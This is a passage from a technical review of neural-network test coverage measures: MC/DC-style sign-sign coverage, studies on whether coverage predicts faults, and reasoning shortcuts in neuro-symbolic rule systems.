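Sign-sign coverage was harder to achieve in deeper networks. All six networks with three or four hidden layers reached at least 98.5%, while three of the four with five hidden layers stayed below 90%. The first network, with three hidden layers, had 99.7% coverage and an adversarial share of 18.9%, compared with 86.7% and 5.8% for the tenth, which had five.

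Sun and colleagues regard a network as robust if its coverage is high and its adversarial share is low. That standard is awkward to apply to these two networks, because the tenth has fewer adversarial pairs but the tests also covered less of it. Between 81% and 94% of the sign-sign pairs contained no adversarial example, so in most of them the change in the decision neuron probably did not alter the digit that the network predicted.

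The value-value scores are less informative than they look because Sun and colleagues, to save time, set no minimum change for the condition neuron. Any two tests that leave all the signs in a layer unchanged and increase the decision neuron's value fivefold therefore cover every neuron in that layer at once.

They also tried a form of sign-sign coverage that requires less computation because it considers only the ten largest weights into each decision neuron. In the tenth network, this reduced the pairs between hidden layers from 22,852 to 3,020. Coverage and the share of adversarial examples were similar to those for the full measure.

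### Results on larger networks

Sun and colleagues used gradient search on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of ten kinds of object, and reached more than 90% sign-sign coverage. The 2019 version, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* by Sun, Huang and colleagues, adds that 84.36% of the generated tests were adversarial.

The concolic experiments produced very different figures. Under sign-sign coverage, Sun and colleagues found adversarial shares of only 0.36% on CIFAR-10 and 0.02% on MNIST. Neuron coverage, the weaker measure, gave 13.93% on MNIST. The experiments differed in several ways, including how many neurons they tested, so these figures aren't directly comparable. But a range from 0.36% to 84.36% for the same measure and dataset suggests that the adversarial share depends heavily on how the tests are generated. Later evaluations also cast doubt on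 the connection. For example, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found a negative correlation between sign-sign coverage and the share of adversarial inputs.

The image classifier VGG16 has millions of neurons, too many to test every pair, so Sun and colleagues sampled 2,000 pairs. They used arbitrary groups of neurons as the conditions. With groups of up to 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of a layer, the share of adversarial examples was 10.5%, 13.6% and 14.6%, respectively. In one adversarial example, the network labeled a slightly altered picture of a traffic light as "lipstick".

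The 2019 paper also compares two MNIST networks, one with 14,208 hidden neurons and one with 1,536. Their sign-sign coverage was almost the same, at 99.7% and 100%, so the coverage score did not show which network was weaker. The generated tests indicated that it was the smaller one, since 7.6% of its tests were adversarial, compared with 1.6% of the larger network's. A separate attack with the fast gradient sign method also fooled the smaller network more easily.

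### Coverage from ordinary images

In another experiment in the 2019 paper, Sun and colleagues measured coverage on MNIST images without generating any tests. They started with only images of the digit 0, then added the images of 1, and so on up to 9. Neuron coverage was above 90% with the zeros alone, while sign-sign coverage rose steadily with each new digit. They conclude that sign-sign coverage is a good indicator of how varied a test set is.

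However, each new digit also adds about a thousand images, and adding tests can never lower coverage, because every pair already in the set remains there. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured how test-set size affects coverage for three MNIST networks. The table shows their results for 100 and 6,400 images.

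| Measure | Five-layer network | Six-layer network | Seven-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 1.9% → 5.8% | 14.4% → 35.7% | 1.9% → 11.9% |
| Value-sign | 7.7% → 23.1% | 54.0% → 56.8% | 13.0% → 15.3% |
| Sign-value | 21.2% → 63.5% | 8.2% → 30.3% | 1.3% → 8.6% |
| Value-value | 100% → 100% | 66.9% → 67.4% | 14.9% → 15.7% |

Sign-sign coverage at least doubled on every network. The scores also vary widely between networks that do the same task and differ by only one or two layers, so no score is an obvious threshold for thorough testing. Value-sign coverage of the seven-layer network fell from 15.7% with 3,200 images to 15.3% with 6,400, which can't happen if the larger set contains the smaller one.

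### The cost of strict coverage

The process can be slow on a somewhat larger network. In *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, a tutorial for the group's software, Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) ran the linear-programming method on a classifier for small pictures of clothing. Ten attempts took just under 15 minutes and produced three new tests, none of them adversarial, with sign-sign coverage of 0.0034%. At that rate, full coverage would take about 300 days, even if every neuron pair could be covered.

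The tool started from 100 images but reported their coverage as 0%. Berthier and colleagues explain that checking every combination of the initial images would take too much computation or would lack a precise meaning. The reported score therefore differs from the one defined by the formula, which counts any two suitable tests in the set.

The tool also has a looser version, based on gradient search, that lets several condition neurons change sign together. When up to a tenth of them could change, ten attempts produced seven tests and 1.37% coverage, about 400 times as much. But a pair in which many conditions change can't show which of them mattered. Condition/decision coverage has the same weakness for "A or B".

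Measurements of the signs can also be wrong. In a network that recognizes activities such as walking from phone sensors, the tool could read most layers only after the ReLU had replaced negative sums with 0. It therefore counted all the neurons in those layers as active and could not detect any sign changes there. A single random input gave 99.4% neuron coverage.

### What no longer corresponds to MC/DC

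A neuron has no stated meaning, unlike a condition such as "no default in the past year". In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) argue that the conditions in MC/DC are meant to describe scenarios, but engineers can't enforce what an individual neuron means and can only study it after training. They doubt that covering a network's internal structure has much direct benefit, and propose covering combinations of real-world circumstances instead. Their criticism supports their own method, although they describe the two approaches as complementary.

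Larger units don't solve this problem by themselves. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) treats each whole feature map, which contains one pattern detector's responses across an image, as a condition. Berthier and colleagues describe a version that summarizes each layer with a few statistical components, divides their values into ranges, and checks which combinations of ranges occur in successive layers. In the clothing classifier, three components captured less than a fifth of the variation in each of the first two layers examined. This version also records only which combinations occurred, so it doesn't show that one component affected another.

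The score also depends on how the network is built, as a program's score depends on its layout. If an engineer replaces one neuron with two identical copies and halves the weights leading out of each, the network gives the same answers. But the copies always change sign together, so neither can have a sign-sign pair, just as strongly coupled conditions have no strict pair in MC/DC.

Some kinds of network fit the scheme poorly. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) objects that the criteria assume a fully connected network whose signals move in one direction, and that they don't extend to recurrent or attention networks. The claim about full connection is too strong, since Sun and colleagues tested convolutional networks, in which each neuron is connected to only part of the previous layer. But attention layers, which language models use, recalculate some of their weights for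 each input, so their neurons have no fixed weighted sum of conditions.

All four measures check only for an effect from one layer to the next. Later layers can cancel that effect, just as later logic kept many faults from reaching the outputs of the avionics systems. Unless the condition is in the last hidden layer, even a pair that held all the other neurons' values fixed would show only that one neuron affects another, not that the prediction depends on either.

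Finally, engineers can check a missing pair in flight software against written requirements, but no requirement specifies that n21 should affect n31. If the pair remains uncovered, the search may have failed or the effect may be impossible, and neither is necessarily a defect. A covered pair is no easier to judge, because if a pedestrian detector relies on the road surface in the background, the neurons that respond to the road can have as much coverage as those that respond to people.

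## Experiments on whether neural network coverage finds faults

The adversarial shares in the original experiments varied too much to settle whether higher coverage helps to find faults. Later experiments address the question more directly, but most of them use simpler measures than sign-sign coverage:

| Measure | What full coverage requires |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Each neuron's output exceeds a threshold in at least one test |
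| Multisection coverage | Each neuron's output falls at least once in every section of its range on the training data |
| Boundary coverage | Each neuron's output goes both above and below that range |
| Strong activation coverage | Each neuron's output goes above that range |
| Surprise coverage | The tests include every degree of difference from the training data, judged by the network's internal activity |

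None of these measures compares two tests to see whether one neuron affects another. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the variants based on MC/DC, which have been tested far less.

### The search for adversarial inputs

The best-known objection to neural coverage is that the failures credited to it were found by adversarial search. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out that coverage measures divide a network's possible internal states into many small regions. In a preliminary experiment, they found adversarial examples spread throughout these regions, while natural examples were very sparse. A tool that searches for adversarial examples can therefore find them almost anywhere, and it will probably enter new regions as it does so. Coverage and the number of failures then rise together, even if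 coverage does not help the search.

This objection applies to the gradient search by Sun and colleagues, which starts with a technique for fooling networks. To show that coverage helped, they would need to compare their search with an equally long one that ignored coverage.

In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added a term rewarding neuron coverage to existing attack algorithms and examined the resulting tests. Higher coverage came with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a stronger bias towards particular predictions. One possible reason is that optimizing for two objectives at once makes less progress on each. The experiment is evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, but it did not include the MC/DC variants.

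### Test sets of equal size

Some researchers had supported their measures by showing that coverage increased when they added adversarial inputs to a test set. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) show in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that this proves little, because adding ordinary inputs can increase coverage as much. In their experiment, an image classifier's multisection coverage was 58.53% on 5,000 ordinary photographs. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50%.

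Their main study therefore kept test set size fixed. It used nine combinations of network and dataset, for tasks that included classifying images, steering a car and recognizing spoken words. For each combination and attack method, they built 500 test sets with randomly chosen shares of adversarial inputs. They then calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs, which is 1 if the two always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The experiments took more than six months of computing.

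With 1,000 inputs per set, multisection coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4 in only one of the 29 combinations of network, dataset and attack, and a significant negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best among the measures based on individual neurons, with a correlation of at least 0.4 in five combinations.

One form of surprise coverage did better, with moderate to very strong correlations for five of the nine networks, but it depends on an upper limit the tester must choose. When Chen and colleagues lowered that limit, one network's correlation went from 0.71 to −0.86. They suggest that surprise coverage and strong activation coverage might complement each other, but did not test a combination.

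### Ordinary mistakes

A tester may care more about ordinary photographs that the network gets wrong than about adversarial inputs. Chen and colleagues also built test sets from natural inputs alone. Across 61 combinations of network and measure, the correlation between coverage and the share of errors never reached 0.4, and in 45 of them it was not statistically significant.

This result is weaker than it looks, because random test sets from the same data contain similar numbers of errors, which left little variation for any measure to predict. A network with 65% accuracy gets about 350 of every 1,000 inputs wrong, and the number of errors in a random set of 1,000 will rarely differ from that by more than about 30.

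In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) grouped wrongly classified images by their visual features and by the mistake the network made. They counted each group as one fault, because many errors may have a single cause. They then compared coverage with the diversity of the test images, on four datasets and five networks.

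Their most successful diversity measure uses a separate, already trained image network to turn each picture into a list of numbers. Each list is treated as a point in space, so similar pictures lie close together and a varied set spans a larger volume. This volume correlated positively with the number of faults. The coverage measures correlated with neither faults nor diversity.

The method of counting faults may favor diversity somewhat, because image features help define both the faults and the diversity score. Diversity still has a practical advantage, because testers can calculate it without access to the network under test. The comparison left out sign-sign coverage, so it shows only that diversity did better than the simpler measures.

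### Layer-wise coverage

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers published between October 2017 and April 2025. The number of papers dipped slightly in 2021, which the survey connects with growing skepticism about coverage, and recovered from 2022 as researchers proposed new measures. The survey lists all four MC/DC variants but does not test them. It still treats the relationship between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

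Yuan and colleagues introduced one of the newer measures, Neural Coverage (NLC), in 2023. It avoids thresholds by using the exact outputs of all the neurons in a layer. It calculates how much each neuron's output varies over the tests and how strongly each pair of neurons varies together, then adds up the absolute values of these measurements.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the original two tests.

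Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 run first and 100 if they run last. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

The review is about NLC, not the MC/DC variants. The variants' score is a share of neuron pairs, so it has all three properties. These properties make a score easier to interpret but don't make it a good predictor of faults.

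Kim and colleagues also reject the assumption that a set of adversarial inputs should have higher coverage than an ordinary test set. In conventional software, a single test that exposes a fault usually covers less code than a full set of passing tests. A test set of only unusual inputs for a neural network could likewise reveal many failures and leave most normal behavior untested.

This is a reasonable defense of coverage against some of the negative results, including the weak correlations between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. An earlier study that Chen and colleagues cite found that even for Java programs, coverage has only a low to moderate correlation with fault detection once the number of tests is fixed. But if coverage isn't supposed to predict failures, its supporters need other evidence that a higher score means better testing.

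### Language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, examined whether coverage finds faults in language models. They tested neuron, multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, two versions of NLC, and a measure based on causal relationships between neurons. Their models ranged from older systems such as BERT, with 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to a version of Llama with 7 billion. They excluded sign-sign coverage because it requires so much computation.

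Their most informative experiment separates errors from mere changes to the input. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set. Small changes to letters or words left the predictions the same in one version, while similar changes made them wrong in the other. For example, when a model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong.

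Adding altered text increased coverage by almost the same amount whether or not the alteration caused an error. In Llama-type models, strong activation coverage rose by 21.8 percentage points with harmless changes and 22.6 points with harmful ones. Averaged over all measures and model types, the difference was about 0.3 points. Some of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to help a tester much.

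Coverage was better at comparing the variety of test sets. Ren and colleagues measured coverage for a set of texts from one category, an equally large set from two categories, and a smaller set from one category. The sets ranked as expected by coverage in 30 of 33 cases. In another classification experiment, coverage was usually higher for 5,000 different texts than for many altered copies of a few texts, and the full expected ranking held in 26 of 33 cases.

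The second experiment follows a design by Yuan and colleagues. Kim and colleagues criticize this design because a network may respond in varied ways to altered copies that look repetitive to a person. This objection applies less to the comparison of categories. However, a tester with labeled examples can count the categories, so coverage would be most useful for choosing a varied sample before it is labeled.

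### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for new failures. Their program started with 1,000 texts and made small changes to them, such as replacing a word with a synonym. If an altered text raised coverage without causing an error, the program kept it and changed it further. The table shows how many of 10,000 generated texts caused a classification error.

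| Guidance | Texts that caused an error |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Guiding changes with all three measures together produced 29% more failures than unguided changes, which is the best evidence here that different measures can complement one another. This combined guidance took only about 265 seconds for classification. For models that generate text, it took about 7,700 seconds and reduced output quality more than random changes did.

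The comparison may still overstate how much coverage helps. The guided program can alter the same text several times, while the unguided one seems to have altered only the original texts. A text that has been altered more times is more likely to cause an error, whatever the reason for keeping it. A search that kept the same number of altered texts, chosen at random, would separate the effect of coverage from that of repeated changes.

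### Results for the MC/DC variants

Direct evidence about the MC/DC variants comes mainly from *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*. It reports scores for standard test sets on three networks that recognize handwritten digits (LeNet), one that classifies photographs (ResNet20), and one that estimates an airplane's position relative to the runway centerline (TinyTaxiNet). The paper groups neurons into feature maps to make larger networks manageable.

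| Measure | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 100% | 67.6% |
| Sign-sign | 5.8% | 44.2% | 10.6% | 24.7% | 27.6% |
| Sign-value | 63.5% | 35.7% | 8.4% | 51.6% | 28.6% |
| Value-sign | 23.1% | 58.2% | 13.7% | 52.2% | 41.7% |
| Value-value | 100% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 99.6% | 46.9% |

Sign-sign coverage is much harder to achieve than neuron coverage, so it leaves more room to distinguish between test sets. But the three LeNet scores differ widely on the same images, as do the scores for the five-, six- and seven-layer networks, so a low score may reflect the design of the network as much as any weakness in the tests.

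The overview also includes three experiments on digit classifiers in which the size of the test set stayed the same:

| Change to the test set | Sign-sign | Sign-value | Value-sign | Value-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten digits instead of one | stays at 0% | stays at 0% | rises | rises |
| 10% adversarial images | rises from 0% | rises | rises | hardly changes |
| 10% images that trigger a backdoor | stays at 0% | falls slightly | falls slightly | stays at 100% |

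The sets in these experiments contained only 800 or 1,000 images. At that size, sign-sign coverage was zero for every set of natural images, so it was no higher for sets with ten kinds of digit than for less varied sets with one. This conflicts with the original claim that sign-sign coverage is a good indicator of variety, although grouping neurons into feature maps may have affected the result.

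The adversarial experiment is more favorable, since coverage rose for three of the four variants. However, it did not include harmless changes of similar size for comparison, as Ren and colleagues later did for other measures. The images also came from the strongest of five attack settings, so coverage may have risen because the images were unusual rather than because they caused errors.

In the backdoor experiment, the network had learned from altered training images to classify any picture with a white square in the corner as a 7. Replacing 10% of the test images with pictures containing the square lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 89.6%. The new images exposed a serious fault, but coverage did not rise under any of the four variants. Multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage did rise.

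Chen and colleagues add one result for sign-sign coverage. They built 200 test sets of 1,000 images for a photograph classifier and found a correlation of −0.54 between coverage and the share of adversarial images. Sets with more adversarial images thus tended to have lower sign-sign coverage. For the same network and attack, the correlations for five simpler measures based on neurons were all between −0.18 and 0.12. (The negative correlation in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* appears to be the same result under a later title, so it should not count as separate evidence.)

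This is a clear negative result, but only for one network and one attack. The choice of attack can greatly change the correlation. For another network in the study, the correlation for strong activation coverage was 0.72 with one attack and 0.06 with another.

There are so few results mainly because of the computation required. Neuron coverage requires examining each test once, but sign-sign coverage requires comparing tests in pairs, and 10,000 tests form about 50 million pairs. Ren and colleagues estimate that for S tests and m neurons, the computation grows in proportion to S × (S − 1) × m², compared with S × m for neuron coverage.

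The estimate seems to overstate how quickly the work grows with the number of neurons. For each pair of tests, a program can record which neurons changed sign, find the layers where only one did, and mark the neurons that changed in the next layer. This takes a number of steps roughly proportional to m, not m². The number of test pairs is harder to reduce. With 10,000 tests, sign-sign coverage would still need thousands of times as much work as neuron coverage, not counting the work of running the network. The overview gives no running times for the four variants, so it doesn't show how much time feature maps save.

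None of these studies measures whether the MC/DC variants help find ordinary mistakes, and none applies them to a language model. Answering Li and colleagues would also require comparing test generation for sign-sign coverage with an equally long adversarial search that ignores coverage, which none of the studies does.

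## Rules whose conditions are predicted by a neural network

Unlike neurons, the conditions in a neuro-symbolic system have stated meanings. The rule is explicit, so a tester can calculate its independence pairs as for ordinary code. The weak point is the network that supplies the truth values, because an output named "pedestrian" may respond to something else. Tests can reach full MC/DC with every decision correct even if the network has swapped the meanings of two conditions.

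### Two swapped concepts

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the problem with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". The network estimates both concepts from a dashcam picture. Suppose it has learned them the wrong way round:

| What is in the picture | Network's "red light" | Network's "pedestrian" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
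| Neither | no | no | go |
| Red light only | no | yes | stop |
| Pedestrian only | yes | no | stop |
| Both | yes | yes | stop |

All four decisions are correct. A tester who sets the concepts by hand can run the rule with TF, FT and FF, which gives full strict MC/DC. But this tests only the rule, because it doesn't use the network.

Testing with pictures covers the network as well as the rules. The tester takes a picture of an empty road and makes two copies, adding only a red light to one and only a pedestrian to the other. Each addition correctly changes the decision from "go" to "stop". Comparing each copy with the original shows that the system's decision depends on red lights and on pedestrians, but it doesn't show which of the network's predicted concepts changed the decision.

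Recording the network's concept values for these three pictures doesn't reveal the swap either, because the record still contains FF, FT and TF and coverage is still 100%. The swap shows only when somebody compares the concept values with what is in the pictures, or when another rule treats the two concepts differently.

Coverage of the recorded values can catch cruder mistakes. If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light and never reports a pedestrian, the decisions are still correct, but no test makes "pedestrian" true, so its pair is missing.

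Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, describe another mistake of this sort. Their digit classifier gets no labeled examples of 6, but it does get a rule that if a picture looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by never reporting a 9 for an upside-down picture. On a test set full of sixes, a coverage tool would show that the "if" part is never true.

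### A rule that separates the concepts

Marconato and colleagues then imagine reusing the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The rule becomes "stop if there is a pedestrian, or if there is a red light and no emergency". Assume that the driver switches the emergency condition on and off, so the network can't get it wrong. Four tests give full strict MC/DC:

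| Situation | Correct decision | Decision with the swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road, no emergency | go | go |
| Pedestrian, no emergency | stop | stop |
| Red light, no emergency | stop | stop |
| Red light, emergency | go | **stop** |

The last test detects the swap, and every full set of tests must include it because the emergency condition affects the decision only when there is a red light and no pedestrian. But the set need not include the dangerous case, in which the swapped system drives on during an emergency with a pedestrian on the road and no red light.

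A network that has passed every picture test under one rule needs new picture tests under another, even if the network hasn't changed. Formal proofs also depend on what the network detects. An engineer might prove that the vehicle always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but with the swapped network, whose "pedestrian" output detects red lights, the proof would only show that the vehicle stops when the network detects a red light.

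### What counts as a reasoning shortcut

Such mistakes can survive training because developers usually label each picture with only the correct decision. Labeling every concept as well is expensive. Without those labels, a network that misidentifies concepts but still produces the right decisions scores as well as one that identifies them as intended.

Let g be the true concept values in an input, α(g) the values that the network reports, and β the rule. For a network that always reports the same values for the same true concepts, Marconato and colleagues call α a reasoning shortcut if:

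- α(g) differs from g for at least one combination of concepts;
- some network of the chosen design could produce α;
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g that occurs in the training data.

A network can therefore have a shortcut that affects only combinations missing from its training data. The full definition also covers networks that split their probability among several readings.

The shortcuts can be counted if the network can learn any α and the training data contains every combination. In the driving rule, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop". The network must predict the first correctly, but it can predict any of the three "stop" combinations for each of the others. There are therefore 3³ = 27 possible mappings, and all but the correct one are shortcuts. For the loan rule "(A or B) and C", three combinations lead to approval and five to rejection, so there are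 3³ × 5⁵ − 1 = 84,374 shortcuts.

"A xor B" has 2² × 2² − 1 = 15 shortcuts, even though changing either condition always changes the decision. MC/DC tests whether changing a condition can change the decision. Fixing what a condition means requires the reverse, that the condition's value can be worked out from the decision. The values of two or more conditions can't all be worked out from a single yes-or-no decision, so under these assumptions every rule with two or more conditions has shortcuts.

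### When the rules fix the meaning

Shortcuts disappear if every combination of concepts produces a different output. Marconato and colleagues compare "A or B" with a task whose output is 2A + B, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a network that always gets the output right must also get both concepts right.

Bortolotti and colleagues proved a more general theorem in 2025. If the count of shortcuts is zero, any system that fits the training outputs as well as possible has learned the intended concepts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, one definite set of concepts for each input and one output for each set. It also assumes that a system can't gain by hedging between readings that lead to different outputs.

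The design of the network can reduce the number of shortcuts. If the two conditions of "A xor B" come from separate pictures, and the same network reads each picture alone, only one of the 15 shortcuts remains, in which the network reverses every value. This doesn't work for the driving task as described, because the red light and the pedestrian appear in the same picture.

More varied examples also help. Suppose a network learns to read digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 rules out any misreading of 5, and therefore of 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then rules out any misreading of 3, and therefore of 2.

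Another option is to train on several tasks at once. Marconato and colleagues suggest requiring the product as well as the sum of the same two pairs of digits. A network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets the right sum (9) and product (20), so their claim that this leaves only the intended reading isn't quite right. Like "or", addition and multiplication ignore the order of their inputs, so neither can detect a swap. Requiring a third output, whether the first digit is larger than the second, does determine all four digits.

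### Symmetries and the cost of checking

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat reasoning shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem. The network's outputs are the variables, the concept names are their possible values, and the rules are the constraints. There are no shortcuts if the problem has only one solution. For most of their theory, they assume that each name is assigned to exactly one output.

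One check for shortcuts is to swap two names in the intended solution and see whether the clues still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut, as in the driving rule. Takemura and colleagues call a set of rules *discriminative* if no such swap turns one valid solution into another. They prove that this property is necessary for ruling out shortcuts, but not sufficient.

The counterexample has three symbols that stand for 0, 1 and 2. The rules require the second to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, counting 0 as the number after 2. The intended solution is 0, 1, 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy both rules. A tester who tried only swaps would miss these two shortcuts. One correct label for any of the symbols would exclude both.

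Deciding whether a set of rules has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. One alternative solution is enough to prove that a shortcut exists, and a program can check it quickly, but no known method rules out all alternatives quickly in every case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and choosing the smallest set of fixes from a given list is NP-hard.

In practice the search can still be quick. Takemura and colleagues ran it on eight benchmark tasks, stopping at 10,000 solutions, and it took about half a second at most. They then removed shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one network output at a time:

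| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts if names can repeat | Shortcuts if each name is used once | Outputs fixed to remove all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (shapes and colors) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (pairs of objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
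| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

In the digit tasks, the rules make most labels unnecessary. In BDD-OIA, Takemura and colleagues had to fix all 21 outputs, so the rules did not reduce the number of labels needed. The counts for the last four tasks come from only two to eight made-up examples each, and a full training set would probably leave fewer shortcuts. The two failures are hard to explain because each step of the method fixes a new output, so 8 steps should always be enough for CLE4EVR and 21 for SDD-OIA.

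Shortcuts often come from symmetries, which are ways to relabel the concepts and still satisfy the rules. Takemura and colleagues define a symmetry as a single relabeling applied to all the outputs. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, objects that this definition doesn't fit tasks that mix kinds of values, such as colors and shapes.

The CLE4EVR rule requires two objects to match in color, shape and material, so swapping red and blue on both objects keeps them matching. But when Xu forced all the attributes into one numbered list to apply the original definition, symmetries failed to account for 90.91% of the pairs of solutions. When each output had its own relabeling, symmetries accounted for every pair. Xu doesn't dispute the published shortcut counts.

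For true-or-false conditions, Xu proves that relabelings of this kind account for all the alternatives exactly when the combinations that satisfy the rule are the solutions of a set of "xor" equations. "A xor B" meets this requirement, but "A or B" does not, because three combinations satisfy it and the number of solutions of such equations is always a power of two. A search limited to Xu's relabelings would miss the swap of "red light" and "pedestrian", because it exchanges two conditions rather than the values of one.

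Xu also trained networks on digit arithmetic and looked for misread digits that left the answer correct. All 94 cases occurred when the target product was 0. If one digit is 0, the other doesn't affect the product, much as a pedestrian masks the traffic light in the driving rule. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like 0, the errors moved to pairs containing 7. Many of the 94 may be ordinary misreadings masked by the 0. Independent errors at the networks' usual rates would produce about 6.2 such cases per training run, compared with the 9.4 that Xu observed.

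### Remedies

A few labeled concepts can make a large difference. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses labeled examples as reference points, or *prototypes*. The network maps each picture to a point in space and assigns the picture the concept whose prototype is nearest. Training still rewards correct outputs, but each adjustment also depends on how close a picture lies to the prototypes.

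Using prototypes with one labeled example per concept raised the average F1 score of the concepts from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task with colored shapes. The baseline was DeepProbLog, a standard neuro-symbolic system, without prototypes. The F1 score reflects both missed concepts and false alarms.

Shortcuts are harder to prevent on real driving pictures. In Marconato and colleagues' summary of remedies, labeled concepts and prototypes each prevented all shortcuts on digit arithmetic and two visual logic tasks, but none of the four methods tried on BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving pictures, did. One reason may be that labels for some combinations of concepts don't guarantee correct readings of the others. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report a significant improvement on BDD-OIA, though some shortcuts could still remain.

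Developers can also add a rule, such as the one Marconato and colleagues suggest, which forbids a red light and a green light in the same scene. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would break this rule whenever a picture showed a pedestrian and a green light. This remedy works only if the training data includes such pictures, and the summary lists no test of it.

How a system connects the network to its rules also matters. Takemura and Inoue tie each network output to a single logical statement, so one can trace a broken rule directly to the output responsible. In their digit experiments, this reduced shortcuts compared with earlier methods.

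A tester without concept labels can train several networks and compare the concepts they predict. If two networks make the same correct decisions but predict different concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are correct, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

A network usually outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each concept. Soft logic applies the rule directly to these numbers by replacing "and" with arithmetic, so that training can improve the network in small steps. Suppose the score for "A and B and C" is a·b·c, and the decision is "yes" if the score is at least 0.5. If b = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the score is 0.45a, which rises from 0 to 0.45 as a rises from 0 to 1. The score depends on a, but the decision is "no" for every value of a because the score never reaches 0.5.

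In general, a can change this decision only if b·c is at least 0.5. A tester who first rounded the numbers would wrongly conclude that a can change the decision here, because b and c would both count as true, and flipping A in the ordinary rule would then flip the decision.

Takemura and Inoue list three common versions of soft "and", and these give different results for the same b and c:

| Version of "and" | Score at a = 0 | Score at a = 1 | Can a change the decision? |
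|---|---|---|---|
| Product: a·b·c | 0 | 0.45 | no |
| Gödel: the smallest of the three | 0 | 0.5 | yes, just |
| Łukasiewicz: a + b + c − 2, or 0 if that is negative | 0 | 0.4 | no |

In the product version, the score changes with a at the rate b·c. When b and c are each 0 or 1, this rate equals the Boolean difference for A, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For values in between, the rate measures the effect on the score but doesn't show whether the score crosses the threshold, so an independence pair for a soft rule has to compare decisions. The pair also has to use values of b and c that the network really produces, because setting both to 1 by hand would make A look influential even if it isn't on real inputs.

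Long rules make the problem worse. The product of seven conditions at 0.9 each is 0.478, so the decision is "no" even though every condition is very likely true.

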